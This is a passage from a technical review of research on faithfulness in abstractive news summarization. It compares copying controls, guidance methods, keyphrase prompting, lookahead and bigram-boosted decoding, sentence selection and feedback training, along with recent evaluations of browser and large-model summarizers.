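| Loss Truncation | 79.55 | 87.17 | 87.78 | −0.6 |
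| DAE | 78.23 | 86.33 | 87.53 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.58 | 84.17 | 81.70 | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation and DAE are both more faithful than ordinary BART, but neither beats a model trained on more extractive examples. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from such methods comes from copying. On WikiHow, a collection of how-to instructions, however, DAE was more faithful than models that copied a similar amount, so the result depends partly on the data.

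The differences are small for a study of this size. Each score is based on 600 answers, so the gap between the curve and either Loss Truncation or DAE would have a standard error of about 1.7 points even if all the answers were independent. Both methods could plausibly lie on the curve or slightly above it.

Ordinary BART falls below the curve, which also complicates the conclusion. Loss Truncation scored 3.8 points higher than BART, and its share of copied words was 3.4 points higher. On this flat part of the curve, that much extra copying accounts for only 0.6 points of the gain. Most of the gain came from closing the gap between BART and the curve, which the extra copying doesn't explain.

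The gap may exist because BART learned from a mixture of styles. The curve flattens as copying increases, so a model that copies heavily in some headlines and lightly in others will average below it. For example, taking half the headlines from the most abstractive control model and half from the most extractive would give a copied-word share of 68.6 and a faithfulness of 80.5, compared with 83.9 on the curve at that share. Guidance could improve faithfulness by making a model's behaviour more consistent.

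The selector can score above the curve, but its advantage shrinks as the copied-word share rises. A stricter version, with a share of 79.92, scored only 0.15 points above the curve. Choosing headlines with the annotators' own judgments instead of an automatic checker gave a faithfulness of 98.0 at a share of 63.55, about 17 points above the curve. That figure is too optimistic because the same judgments were used to choose and grade the headlines, but it does show that for most articles at least one of the four models had written a faithful headline.

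### Copying and cleaner training data

The control curve doesn't completely isolate the effect of copying. A reference made up almost entirely of article words can contain few names that the article lacks. So when Ladhak and colleagues trained a model on the most extractive quarter of the data, they gave it cleaner examples as well as teaching it to copy.

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, avoided this problem by changing how much a trained model copies as it writes. Their method multiplies the probability of a summary by a penalty for every stretch of words copied from the article. For a stretch of length f, the penalty is:

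λₕ(f) = 2^(−f²/h²)

With h = 4, a copied stretch of four words halves the summary's probability, and a stretch of eight words divides it by 16. Two separate stretches of four words divide it by only 4, so the model can still reuse names and short phrases. Using 1/λₕ instead of λₕ rewards copying.

They measured abstractiveness with MINT, a score that combines several measures of overlap with the article and runs from 0% for a fully copied summary to 100%. For each setting, annotators judged one sentence from each of 600 summaries.

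| BART model | Decoding | Abstractiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | copying rewarded | 9.7 | 94.8 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | unchanged | 17.6 | 91.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | mild penalty (h = 4) | 43.5 | 87.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | strong penalty (h = 2) | 70.8 | 76.7 |
| XSum | copying strongly rewarded | 55.8 | 53.7 |
| XSum | unchanged | 80.8 | 45.3 |
| XSum | strong penalty (h = 2) | 88.3 | 40.7 |

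Copying affects faithfulness even when the model and its training data stay the same, but the effect is smaller than the difference between the two models. Trend lines through the results put the CNN/Daily Mail model at 84.4% faithfulness and the XSum model at 56.7% when the summaries from both are 50% abstractive. Copying can't explain this 28-point gap. The XSum figures are also generous, because the annotators saw the original opening sentence, which the model had not seen, restored to each article.

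The many unsupported details in the XSum references are the most likely cause of the gap, although the two models also summarized different articles. A comparison on Multi-News, where each summary covers a group of articles, holds more constant. Dreyer and colleagues trained one model on the first 800 words of each group and another on the first 500, using the same references. More of the references therefore contained details missing from the 500-word model's input. At 50% abstractiveness, the 500-word model's faithfulness was 64.4%, compared with 68.9% for the 800-word model. The 500-word model also had less source text when writing its summaries, so training may not account for the whole difference.

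This supports the idea that models trained on cleaner data invent less, but it has little to do with guidance itself. Filtering can also help an unguided model, as it seemed to in FROST's ratings, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### Whether guided models copy more

Dou and colleagues provide the best evidence against the idea that guidance improves faithfulness only by increasing copying. More copying should lead to fewer new words, but summaries from their guided model, GSum, contained more new words than those from unguided BertAbs, and raters still found them more faithful.

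The evidence is limited, partly because a count of new words and phrases doesn't measure the length of copied passages. One sentence-guided summary reproduced an entire guidance sentence word for word, so some summaries may copy long passages while others rephrase more. BertAbs may also lie well below its own control curve, as BART does on Gigaword. If so, guidance could improve faithfulness without making the system better than a well-chosen control. There is no matching count for the BART version of GSum, which Wang and colleagues evaluated.

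No published study seems to place GSum, SEASON or FROST on a control curve of either kind. Ladhak and colleagues' method suits CNN/Daily Mail poorly because the dataset's references vary too little in how much they copy, but the decoding penalty would work there. When used to reward copying, it raised BART's faithfulness on that dataset by 3.6 points, more than GSum's 2.7-point lead over BART in the yes/no votes. A modest increase in copying would therefore be enough to produce a lead of that size.

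The closest available test involves two older systems that select article content before writing. FastRL selects sentences and rewrites them, and the Bottom-Up system of Gehrmann and colleagues limits which words the summarizer may copy. Durmus and colleagues compared both with a pointer-generator, an unguided network that can copy words from the article. They excluded copied sentences from their faithfulness judgments but counted how many each system produced.

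If copied sentences are always faithful, the overall faithfulness of each system should be:

copied share + (1 − copied share) × faithfulness of the other sentences

| System | Copied sentences | Faithfulness of the rest | Estimated overall | Judged overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 69.6% | 70.1% | 90.9% | 92.5% |
| FastRL | 49.0% | 68.3% | 83.8% | 81.5% |
| Bottom-Up | 25.6% | 64.2% | 73.4% | 67.3% |

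The last column comes from Dreyer and colleagues, who had other annotators judge sentences from the same systems, including copied ones. The estimates are within about 6 points of these figures and rank the systems in the same order. About three-quarters of the estimated gap between the pointer-generator and Bottom-Up comes from how many sentences each copied, and the rest from how accurate their other sentences were.

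In these two systems, selecting content first led to less copying and lower faithfulness. They are weak evidence about GSum, because neither builds on a pretrained model like BART, and both restrict what the summarizer can use instead of adding a signal to the full article. Still, they show that guidance doesn't always affect copying in the same way. A mask that breaks up long copied passages reduces copying, while full sentences supplied as guidance may increase it.

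### Copying more and abstracting better

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024), a study of how language models use and cite sources, gives definitions that make the difference between copying more and abstracting better precise. Let Q be a passage of the source and u a sentence based on it. A quotation repeats the words of Q. A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the information, so Q and u imply each other. In an entailed sentence, Q implies u, but u may leave information out. All three are faithful. A summarizer copies more if it quotes more, and it abstracts better if the source implies more of the sentences it writes in its own words.

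Copying more can make a summary less useful. Dreyer and colleagues showed annotators pairs of CNN/Daily Mail summaries, one from unmodified BART and one from BART with the mild penalty on copying. The annotators found the penalized summary more informative in 46.5% of cases and the unmodified one in 36.5%, although the penalty had lowered faithfulness by about 4 points. On XSum, where the summaries already copied little, they slightly preferred the ones from unmodified BART.

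Some methods improve faithfulness by more than their extra copying would predict. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) describes a decoder that looks ahead to possible continuations and favours the faithful ones. On 200 XSum articles, the decoder raised human-judged faithfulness by 29.9% relative to ordinary decoding and lowered abstractiveness by 7.3%. In Dreyer and colleagues' experiment on XSum, a reward for copying lowered abstractiveness by 7.8% and raised faithfulness by 14%. Both studies measured abstractiveness with the MINT score, so copying seems to account for about half of the decoder's gain, though the annotators and base systems differed.

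Changing the training can also make summaries more faithful. *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (2023) teaches a model to reject words in the references that it shouldn't learn to predict. In a human comparison, the model's summaries were more factual than those of a model with ordinary training in 39.3% of cases and less factual in 23.3%. On an automatic measure, its faithfulness rose as its summaries became more abstractive, while Loss Truncation's fell. This suggests that the method does more than increase copying.

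Iyer and Caragea (2026), in *BLooP*, tested something close to pure copying in large language models. As the model writes a summary, their method raises the score of any word that comes right after the summary's latest word somewhere in the article. After "Mill", for example, it would favour "Street" in a summary of the Harwick story. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the bonus multiplies such a word's weight by about 20. The bonus doesn't take into account which parts of the article matter.

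On 50 random examples, annotators found the summaries with the bonus more faithful in 9 cases and less faithful in 4, with 37 ties. Iyer and Caragea describe the improvement as significant, but two equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven about 27% of the time. Informativeness hardly changed, with 24 wins and 26 losses. The summaries used fewer of the new words that appear in the reference, with recall falling from 4.0% to 2.0%. Forced copying therefore gave at most a small gain on a model that was already mostly faithful.

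Copying may matter less as summarizers improve. In the summaries collected for *UniSumEval* (2024), more abstractive writing was associated with lower faithfulness for older summarizers and open language models, but not for commercial models. GPT-3.5's summaries averaged 96.3% on faithfulness, so more copying could raise that score only slightly.

### When guidance doesn't help

Highlighting minor sentences can make a summary leave out key facts without making it unfaithful. Guidance from outside the article can introduce errors, such as GSum's reference to an award-winning "mother-of-two".

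Guidance also fails when it itself contains hallucinations. Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*. They trained Phi-3.5-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, to write a plan before summarizing short stories and television transcripts. The plans consisted of question–answer pairs about details, a list of the main events in order, or both.

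No kind of plan significantly improved the summaries. In a human evaluation, the summaries mostly followed their plans, but the plans contained hallucinations as often as summaries written without a plan did. The model made errors in the plan and then repeated them in the summary. FROST's unedited chains had the same problem on news.

Replacing the model's plans with plans written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, raised faithfulness by 6% and the share of important events included by 10%. Claude had written the training plans from the reference summaries. If it wrote the replacement plans from the references too, they were oracle guidance, and the gains are an upper bound. Two of the researchers judged the summaries, and they covered only five stories. The stories averaged about 7,600 tokens, far longer than a typical news article, so a small model has more chances to misread them.

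## Guiding large language models

GSum, SEASON and FROST need training on a news dataset, but many large language models are available only as online services that users cannot retrain. Users can still steer these models by adding guidance to the prompt, or by having them write several summaries and keeping the best sentences. Developers who can read and change a model's word probabilities can also steer it while it writes.

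### Keyphrases in the prompt

In *Salient Information Prompting to Steer Content in Prompt-based Abstractive Summarization*, Xu, Karim and colleagues (2024) present SigExt, a small model that finds an article's keyphrases so that a program can list them in the prompt. SigExt is separate from the large language model, so the same extractor works with any of them. It learns from 1,000 article–summary pairs:

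1. A program splits the article and the reference summary into phrases by cutting at punctuation and at common words such as "the" and "of".
2. It compares every article phrase with every reference phrase, using the formula below.
3. An article phrase counts as a keyphrase if its best match scores at least 70%.
4. The extractor, based on a language model for long texts called Longformer, learns to predict which phrases are keyphrases.

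similarity(a, b) = (length of the longest character sequence that a and b share) / (length of the longer phrase)

The shared characters must be in the same order but need not be adjacent. "Bridge closure" and "bridge closed" share 12 characters, and the longer phrase has 14, so the score is 86%. "Mill Street bridge" and "Mill Street" score only 61%.

For a new article, SigExt ranks the phrases, drops near-duplicates and keeps the top 10 to 20. The prompt then contains the article, the list of keyphrases and a request for a summary.

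Xu and colleagues tested this on 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles. In the table, recall is the share of the reference's words that the summary contains. AlignScore automatically measures how well the article supports the summary.

| Model | ROUGE-1: plain prompt | With keyphrases | Recall: plain prompt | With keyphrases | AlignScore: plain prompt | With keyphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant | 38.1 | 42.0 | 41.9 | 48.6 | 83.8 | 82.3 |
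| Mistral 7B | 38.9 | 40.9 | 42.6 | 47.9 | 88.8 | 87.0 |
| Falcon 40B | 25.7 | 33.5 | 33.8 | 43.2 | 67.7 | 75.0 |

Recall rose for all three models. Longer summaries explain part of the rise for Mistral and Falcon, whose summaries grew by 12 to 14 words on average across the test datasets, but Claude's grew by fewer than 5.

Annotators then checked 50 of Claude's summaries of CNN articles against lists of single facts that Liu, Fabbri and colleagues drew from the reference summaries. With keyphrases, the share of facts included rose from 43.8% to 52.4%, or from 40.7% to 47.3% with a penalty for extra length. GSum, guided by highlighted sentences, beat BART by 5.7 points on the same measure. Keyphrases therefore seem to improve informativeness at least as much as highlighted sentences did, although the two studies used different articles and base models.

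Both results measure informativeness by what the journalist chose to include, and SigExt learns that choice from reference summaries. A version trained on seven datasets other than CNN/Daily Mail gave Claude a smaller gain, from 38.1 to 40.2 on ROUGE-1.

### Keyphrases and hallucination

The evidence on hallucination comes from AlignScore, because the annotators did not judge faithfulness. On news, scores fell slightly for Claude and Mistral and rose for Falcon. On all three other datasets (chat conversations, scientific papers and council meetings), they rose for Claude and fell for Mistral. Xu and colleagues warn that the risk of added hallucinations depends on the model, where the keyphrases come from and how much an error matters in the application.

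They found that a typical failure in Mistral's summaries was to ignore the negation when the article negated a keyphrase. For example, if the Harwick article said that the council had ruled out a toll on the repaired bridge, the keyphrase list could include "toll" without "ruled out", and the summary might then state that there would be a toll.

Keyphrases from outside the article reduce faithfulness more. The researchers added phrases from the reference summary that did not appear in the article, much like the oracle chains in FROST's experiments. On CNN/Daily Mail, Claude's ROUGE-1 rose from 42.0 to 50.0 while its AlignScore fell from 82.3 to 78.8. On scientific papers, its AlignScore fell from 60.0 to 45.9. The model used the phrases whether or not the article supported them.

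### Why sentence guidance worked differently

Dou and colleagues found that highlighted sentences were the best guidance signal for GSum, well ahead of keywords. In prompts, however, phrases worked better than sentences. When SigExt supplied the guidance, Claude's ROUGE-1 score on CNN/Daily Mail was 42.0 with phrases and 40.3 with whole sentences. The gap was wider on council meetings, where the scores were 42.3 and 36.2.

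Training probably accounts for much of the difference. GSum's decoder learned from about 300,000 examples that its highlighted sentences contain most of the summary's content and need condensing. A large language model has not been trained this way on a particular kind of guidance, so it must infer from the prompt how closely to follow the list of phrases. Mistral tended to use every phrase, and as the list grew, the recall of its summaries rose and their precision fell. Claude kept to the length limit in the prompt, and its results changed less.

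A highlighted sentence includes its subject, verb and any negation, so a model that paraphrases it closely will usually stay faithful. A model given a list of phrases must work out how they relate, and an error there is an intrinsic hallucination. This may be why all four of GSum's signals raised faithfulness ratings for BertAbs, whereas keyphrases had mixed effects on large language models.

The models also differ in how faithful they were without guidance. BertAbs had much room to improve, whereas guidance helped the stronger BART little, if at all. Falcon was the only large language model whose AlignScore rose on news, and it had by far the lowest score without guidance.

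### Looking ahead while writing

A decoder can also receive guidance while it writes, from a program that checks its choices against the article. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* tested this on BART in 2023. Before BART commits to a word, the decoder completes the summary for each candidate word and scores the result for faithfulness. Each candidate yₜ receives the score:

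f(yₜ) = log p(y₁ … yₜ | x) + w · max h(completed summary, x)

The first term is the log-probability of the summary so far, including the candidate. The function h measures how closely the completed summary's words match words in the article x, and w sets the weight of this match. If a candidate has several completions, the formula uses the best one.

For example, suppose BART is generating a sentence about how long the Harwick bridge will be closed. The log-probability is −1.0 for "12" and −1.3 for "14", so ordinary decoding would choose "12". If the completed summaries score 0.88 and 0.93 on h, and w is 10, the totals are 7.8 and 8.0, so guided decoding chooses "14". With these invented numbers, a small difference in faithfulness outweighs a moderate difference in probability.

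The study compared lookahead with ordinary beam search and with reranking. Beam search keeps the ten most probable partial summaries at each step. Reranking takes the ten finished summaries from beam search and selects the one with the best automatic faithfulness score. Three annotators rated 200 summaries per method and dataset for factual errors. For informativeness, annotators saw five summaries of each article and picked the most and least informative. A method's score is the percentage of times they picked its summary as most informative minus the percentage they picked it as least informative.

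| Method | XSum: no factual error | XSum: informativeness | CNN/Daily Mail: no factual error | CNN/Daily Mail: informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 43.5% | 1.8 | 98.0% | 8.5 |
| Reranking | 49.5% | 1.0 | 98.5% | −2.8 |
| Lookahead | 56.5% | 17.7 | 98.5% | 31.0 |

On XSum, lookahead raised the share of error-free summaries by 13 percentage points over beam search, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (z = 2.6). On CNN/Daily Mail, nearly every summary was already error-free, so faithfulness could hardly improve.

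Informativeness rose on both datasets, so lookahead did not trade it for faithfulness. Despite this gain, ROUGE-L fell from 37.1 to 35.3 on XSum and from 30.0 to 28.7 on CNN/Daily Mail. The reason for the gain is unclear, but h may reward specific wording close to the article, which readers may find more informative than a vague sentence.

Lookahead is slow because the decoder writes many summaries that it then discards. For a 60-word summary with ten candidates at each step, it would write nearly 18,000 words. BART took 3 seconds per summary with lookahead, compared with 0.39 seconds when it took the most probable word each time. The researchers cut the time to 0.49 seconds by training a new BART on summaries produced with lookahead. The new model kept about 57% of the improvement on one automatic error measure, but it loses lookahead's advantage of needing no training.

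### Promoting word pairs from the article

Iyer and Caragea argue that lookahead is impractical for models with billions of parameters, because its cost grows with the square of the summary's length. Their method, BLooP, replaces the lookahead with a table of all pairs of neighbouring words in the article's sentences. If L(v) is the model's score for a possible next word v, before the scores become probabilities, and s is the word it has just written, then:

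L′(v) = L(v) + α if the pair (s, v) occurs in the article

L′(v) = L(v) otherwise

Adding α to a score multiplies the word's weight by e^α. The researchers tested values of α on a sample of CNN/Daily Mail articles and chose 3 for Llama 3.1 8B, 4 for Mistral Nemo and 6 for Gemma 2 9B, which multiply the weight by about 20, 55 and 400. BLooP adds no bonus when ending the summary already scores highest, so the bonus doesn't prolong the text.

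Suppose Llama has written "The bridge will close for" and gives "12" a probability of 0.6 and "14" a probability of 0.1 as the next word. If the article contains "for 14 months" and no other likely word follows "for" there, the weight of "14" rises to 2.0. After rescaling, its probability is 0.69, and the model writes the correct figure.

BLooP's table holds only neighbouring words, so BLooP can't check whether a summary attaches a correct phrase to the right fact. It would not prevent the error that Durmus and colleagues found, in which a summarizer gave a woman's date of birth as the date of her death, because it promotes the words of any date in the article.

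BLooP changed Llama's word choice at about 10% of the steps on CNN/Daily Mail. Llama's ROUGE-2 rose from 16.99 to 18.12, while its ROUGE-1 rose only slightly, from 40.16 to 40.35. Gemma's ROUGE-1 fell slightly, from 35.29 to 34.98.

In the earlier comparison of 50 pairs of Llama summaries, people noticed little difference in faithfulness or informativeness, and they judged the two summaries in every pair equally readable. The gain from lookahead on XSum was much clearer, but BART made far more errors there, and lookahead evaluates a whole summary rather than one pair of words.

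### Choosing sentences from several summaries

Reranking picks one complete summary, errors included. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, instead take sentences from several summaries and combine them:

1. The model writes 12 summaries of the same article or group of articles.
2. A program splits them into sentences and removes exact duplicates.
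3. It scores each sentence for relevance and support, and each pair of sentences for similarity.
4. A selector picks sentences up to a fixed number, the budget.
5. The program puts them in the order of the article sentences they most resemble and joins them without rewriting.

Let gᵢ be the relevance of sentence i, based on its ROUGE overlap with the source, and mᵢ its support, which a small fact-checking model called MiniCheck estimates. The sentence's value is:

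uᵢ = λ₁gᵢ + λ₂mᵢ

Let Rᵢⱼ be the similarity of sentences i and j, B the budget, and zᵢ equal to 1 if the selector picks sentence i and 0 if not. The general objective is:

maximize Σᵢ uᵢzᵢ − α Σᵢ<ⱼ Rᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ, subject to Σᵢ zᵢ ≤ B

The first sum rewards relevant, well-supported sentences, and the second penalizes repetition. Suppose the candidates for a two-sentence summary of the Harwick story are:

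- "Harwick council voted to close the Mill Street bridge" (value 0.60)
- "The council will close the bridge on Mill Street" (value 0.55)
- "Inspectors found cracks in two piers" (value 0.45)

The two sentences about the vote have a similarity of 0.9, and the sentence about the cracks has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. With α = 0.34, the two sentences about the vote score 1.15 − 0.31 = 0.84 together. The first sentence and the one about the cracks score 1.05 − 0.03 = 1.02, so the selector picks those two, even though the second sentence scores higher on its own than the third.

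The main experiments use a variant that multiplies qualities instead of adding them. For two sentences with values u₁ and u₂ and similarity k, it maximizes:

u₁² u₂² (1 − k²)

This is the determinant of a small matrix, and the same idea extends to larger sets. Two identical sentences score zero. In the example, the two sentences about the vote score 0.021, while pairing the first sentence with the one about the cracks gives 0.072, so the choice is the same.

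The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, which the paper shortens to Llama-3-8B. AlignScore and FactCC are other automatic measures of faithfulness.

| Measure | Multi-News: one summary | Multi-News: selected sentences | CNN/Daily Mail: one summary | CNN/Daily Mail: selected sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 60.46 | 83.15 | 76.00 | 87.56 |
| AlignScore | 59.04 | 72.56 | 75.08 | 79.56 |
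| FactCC | 38.35 | 53.67 | 46.78 | 51.57 |
| ROUGE-1 | 38.84 | 32.24 | 38.98 | 26.40 |

MiniCheck scores rose partly because the selector uses MiniCheck to choose sentences. The selector does not use AlignScore or FactCC, and their scores also rose, though by less. On Multi-News, AlignScore rose 13.5 points, compared with 22.7 for MiniCheck. The improvement therefore seems real but smaller than the MiniCheck gain.

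Most of the gain comes from the scores and the number of candidates, not from the selector's mathematics. On Multi-News, two simpler selection rules reached 83.03 and 83.30 on MiniCheck, about the same as the determinant-based selector. Using 8 summaries instead of 12 lowered the result to 79.40.

The method can't remove an error that all the candidates share or add a fact that none of them includes. It rescales support scores within each article, so the best-supported candidate always gets the top score, even if it is poorly supported. The determinant variant also fills the whole budget whenever there are enough candidates.

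### What people thought of the selected sentences

The human evaluation suggests that the 12.6-point drop in ROUGE-1 on CNN/Daily Mail does not reflect a heavy loss of informativeness. Twenty undergraduates compared selected and ordinary summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, with half of the summaries generated by BART and half by Llama. They preferred the selected summary 61 times and the ordinary one 26 times, and otherwise saw no difference or were unsure.

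On a scale from 1 to 5, the selected summaries scored 4.47 for consistency with the article, compared with 4.03 for the ordinary ones. They also scored higher for relevance, or capturing the most important information (4.34 versus 3.71). Coherence was about the same (4.36 versus 4.42), although the sentences came from different summaries.

In one example, a tribunal ordered British intelligence to destroy intercepted messages between a Libyan dissident and his lawyers. Llama's single summary devoted a sentence to the refusal of compensation. The selected summary instead included the dissident's claim that Britain had been involved in his kidnapping, which the journalist also put in the reference.

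Only one student judged each pair in the evaluation, so agreement between judges could not be measured. The selected summaries were also longer. With a budget of three sentences, BART's averaged 63 words, compared with 53 for its ordinary summaries. The difference may have been greater in the main experiment. Wang, Wang and Xu report a three-sentence budget for it, but BART's factuality scores are identical to those in a separate test with four sentences, where the averages were 80 and 62 words. The extra length may have raised the relevance ratings, although the students also found the selected summaries more concise.

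### Training on a model's feedback

Writing 12 summaries for every article multiplies the computation each article needs. Developers who can retrain a model can do the extra computation once, during training, by teaching the model to prefer better summaries. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) did this in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*.

In one study, 13 models summarized 14,000 texts from seven fields, including CNN/Daily Mail news. Llama 3 70B judged the summaries sentence by sentence for faithfulness and fact by fact for completeness and conciseness. The researchers then formed pairs of summaries of the same text, where the better one averaged at least 80% across the three qualities and the worse one averaged at least 20 points lower. They used these pairs to train the smaller Llama 3 8B with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better summary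 relative to the worse.

| Model | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on one overall score from an 8B judge | 0.836 | 0.594 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on detailed feedback from a 70B judge | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.931 | 0.596 | 0.487 |

Detailed feedback improved both faithfulness and completeness, and it made the small model as faithful as one nearly ten times its size. A single score from the weaker judge made faithfulness worse. That judge was unreliable. Its scores for individual summaries had a correlation of only 0.36 with human scores, compared with 0.65 for the detailed feedback.

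These automatic scores measure the same three qualities as the feedback, so they may overstate the improvement readers would notice. Completeness rose much less than conciseness, and the trained model still left out nearly two-fifths of the key facts.

### How faithful current summaries are without guidance

Most people who read machine-written news summaries now get them from a general assistant with a standard prompt. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of use in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. In February and March 2026, they used the built-in summary functions of three web browsers to summarize 13,777 political news articles from 15 US outlets, obtaining 41,331 summaries.

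GPT-5.5 split the summaries into sentences and compared each one with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out.

| Browser | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Summaries with every sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge (Copilot) | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
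| Perplexity Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Google Chrome (Gemini) | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |

Under the strict definition of faithfulness, shown in the last column, most of each browser's summaries fail. Edge had the best average but fewer perfect summaries than Comet, so its errors must be spread over more summaries, with fewer in each.

Few of the errors were serious. Xia and colleagues examined 880 sentences by hand and found that most inaccuracies came from loose wording or added background, which tended to be true. They estimate that fewer than 1% of all sentences contained made-up claims. Most unverifiable sentences are therefore more like the correct but unstated "2016" in the Goldsmith reference than like invented names.

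GPT-5.5's labels agreed with human labels on 94% of the checked sentences. Two people who labelled the same 269 sentences agreed on 87%, so people also find it hard to tell loose wording from unsupported wording.

Chrome sometimes returned a plausible summary of an article even when a CAPTCHA blocked the page. The researchers discarded about 630 such summaries, around 4% of Chrome's total. These summaries probably drew on something other than the visible page, which would make them hard to check against it.

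### How complete current summaries are

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) measured informativeness, which the browser study did not. It compared human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 on five kinds of text. For news, it used the DiverseSumm dataset, in which each summary covers several articles about the same event. Three annotators rated each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written it.

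The table gives the human summaries' average score minus the five models' average score on 24 news examples. The second row uses new summaries that the researchers commissioned so that no model could have seen them in training.

| Human summaries | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the dataset | +0.38 | +0.32 | −0.06 | +0.07 |
| Newly written | +0.44 | +0.38 | −0.08 | +0.08 |

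People still wrote more informative and more faithful news summaries than these models, by about a third of a point to under half a point, while the models wrote slightly more coherent text. Automatic checks also found the human summaries more faithful. Four programs compared individual claims with the source articles alone and found support for 81.6% of the claims in the human summaries and 73.7% to 76.3% of those in the models' summaries.

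The results seem to contradict the studies in which readers preferred machine summaries to references. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that asking only for an overall preference favors fluent summaries and hides missing information. This can't be the whole explanation, because their annotators also ranked the human summaries higher overall. Across the five datasets, the human summary beat each model in 66% to 90% of comparisons. The quality of the references probably matters as well, since the crowd workers who wrote this study's new summaries had up to two hours for each, whereas CNN/Daily Mail's references are only joined bullet points.

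The annotators also agreed unusually well. Krippendorff's alpha on news was 0.75 for informativeness and 0.78 for faithfulness, compared with 0.22 for the key-point ratings in Liu, Fabbri and colleagues' study. Only 167 of 787 applicants passed a test that required scoring summaries much as experts did, and the researchers sent reminders whenever agreement dropped. The annotators therefore applied the experts' standard consistently, but that standard may differ from ordinary readers'.

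The study also tested a simple form of self-guidance, in which a prompt told each model to list the three to five most important claims in the source, find the evidence for each, and write the summary from that list. With this prompt, human summaries won 66% of comparisons on informativeness, down from 71%, and 65% on faithfulness, down from 68%. When the models instead corrected their own drafts, the figures were 69% and 64%. These tests used 120 examples, only 24 of them news, so the small differences could be due to chance.
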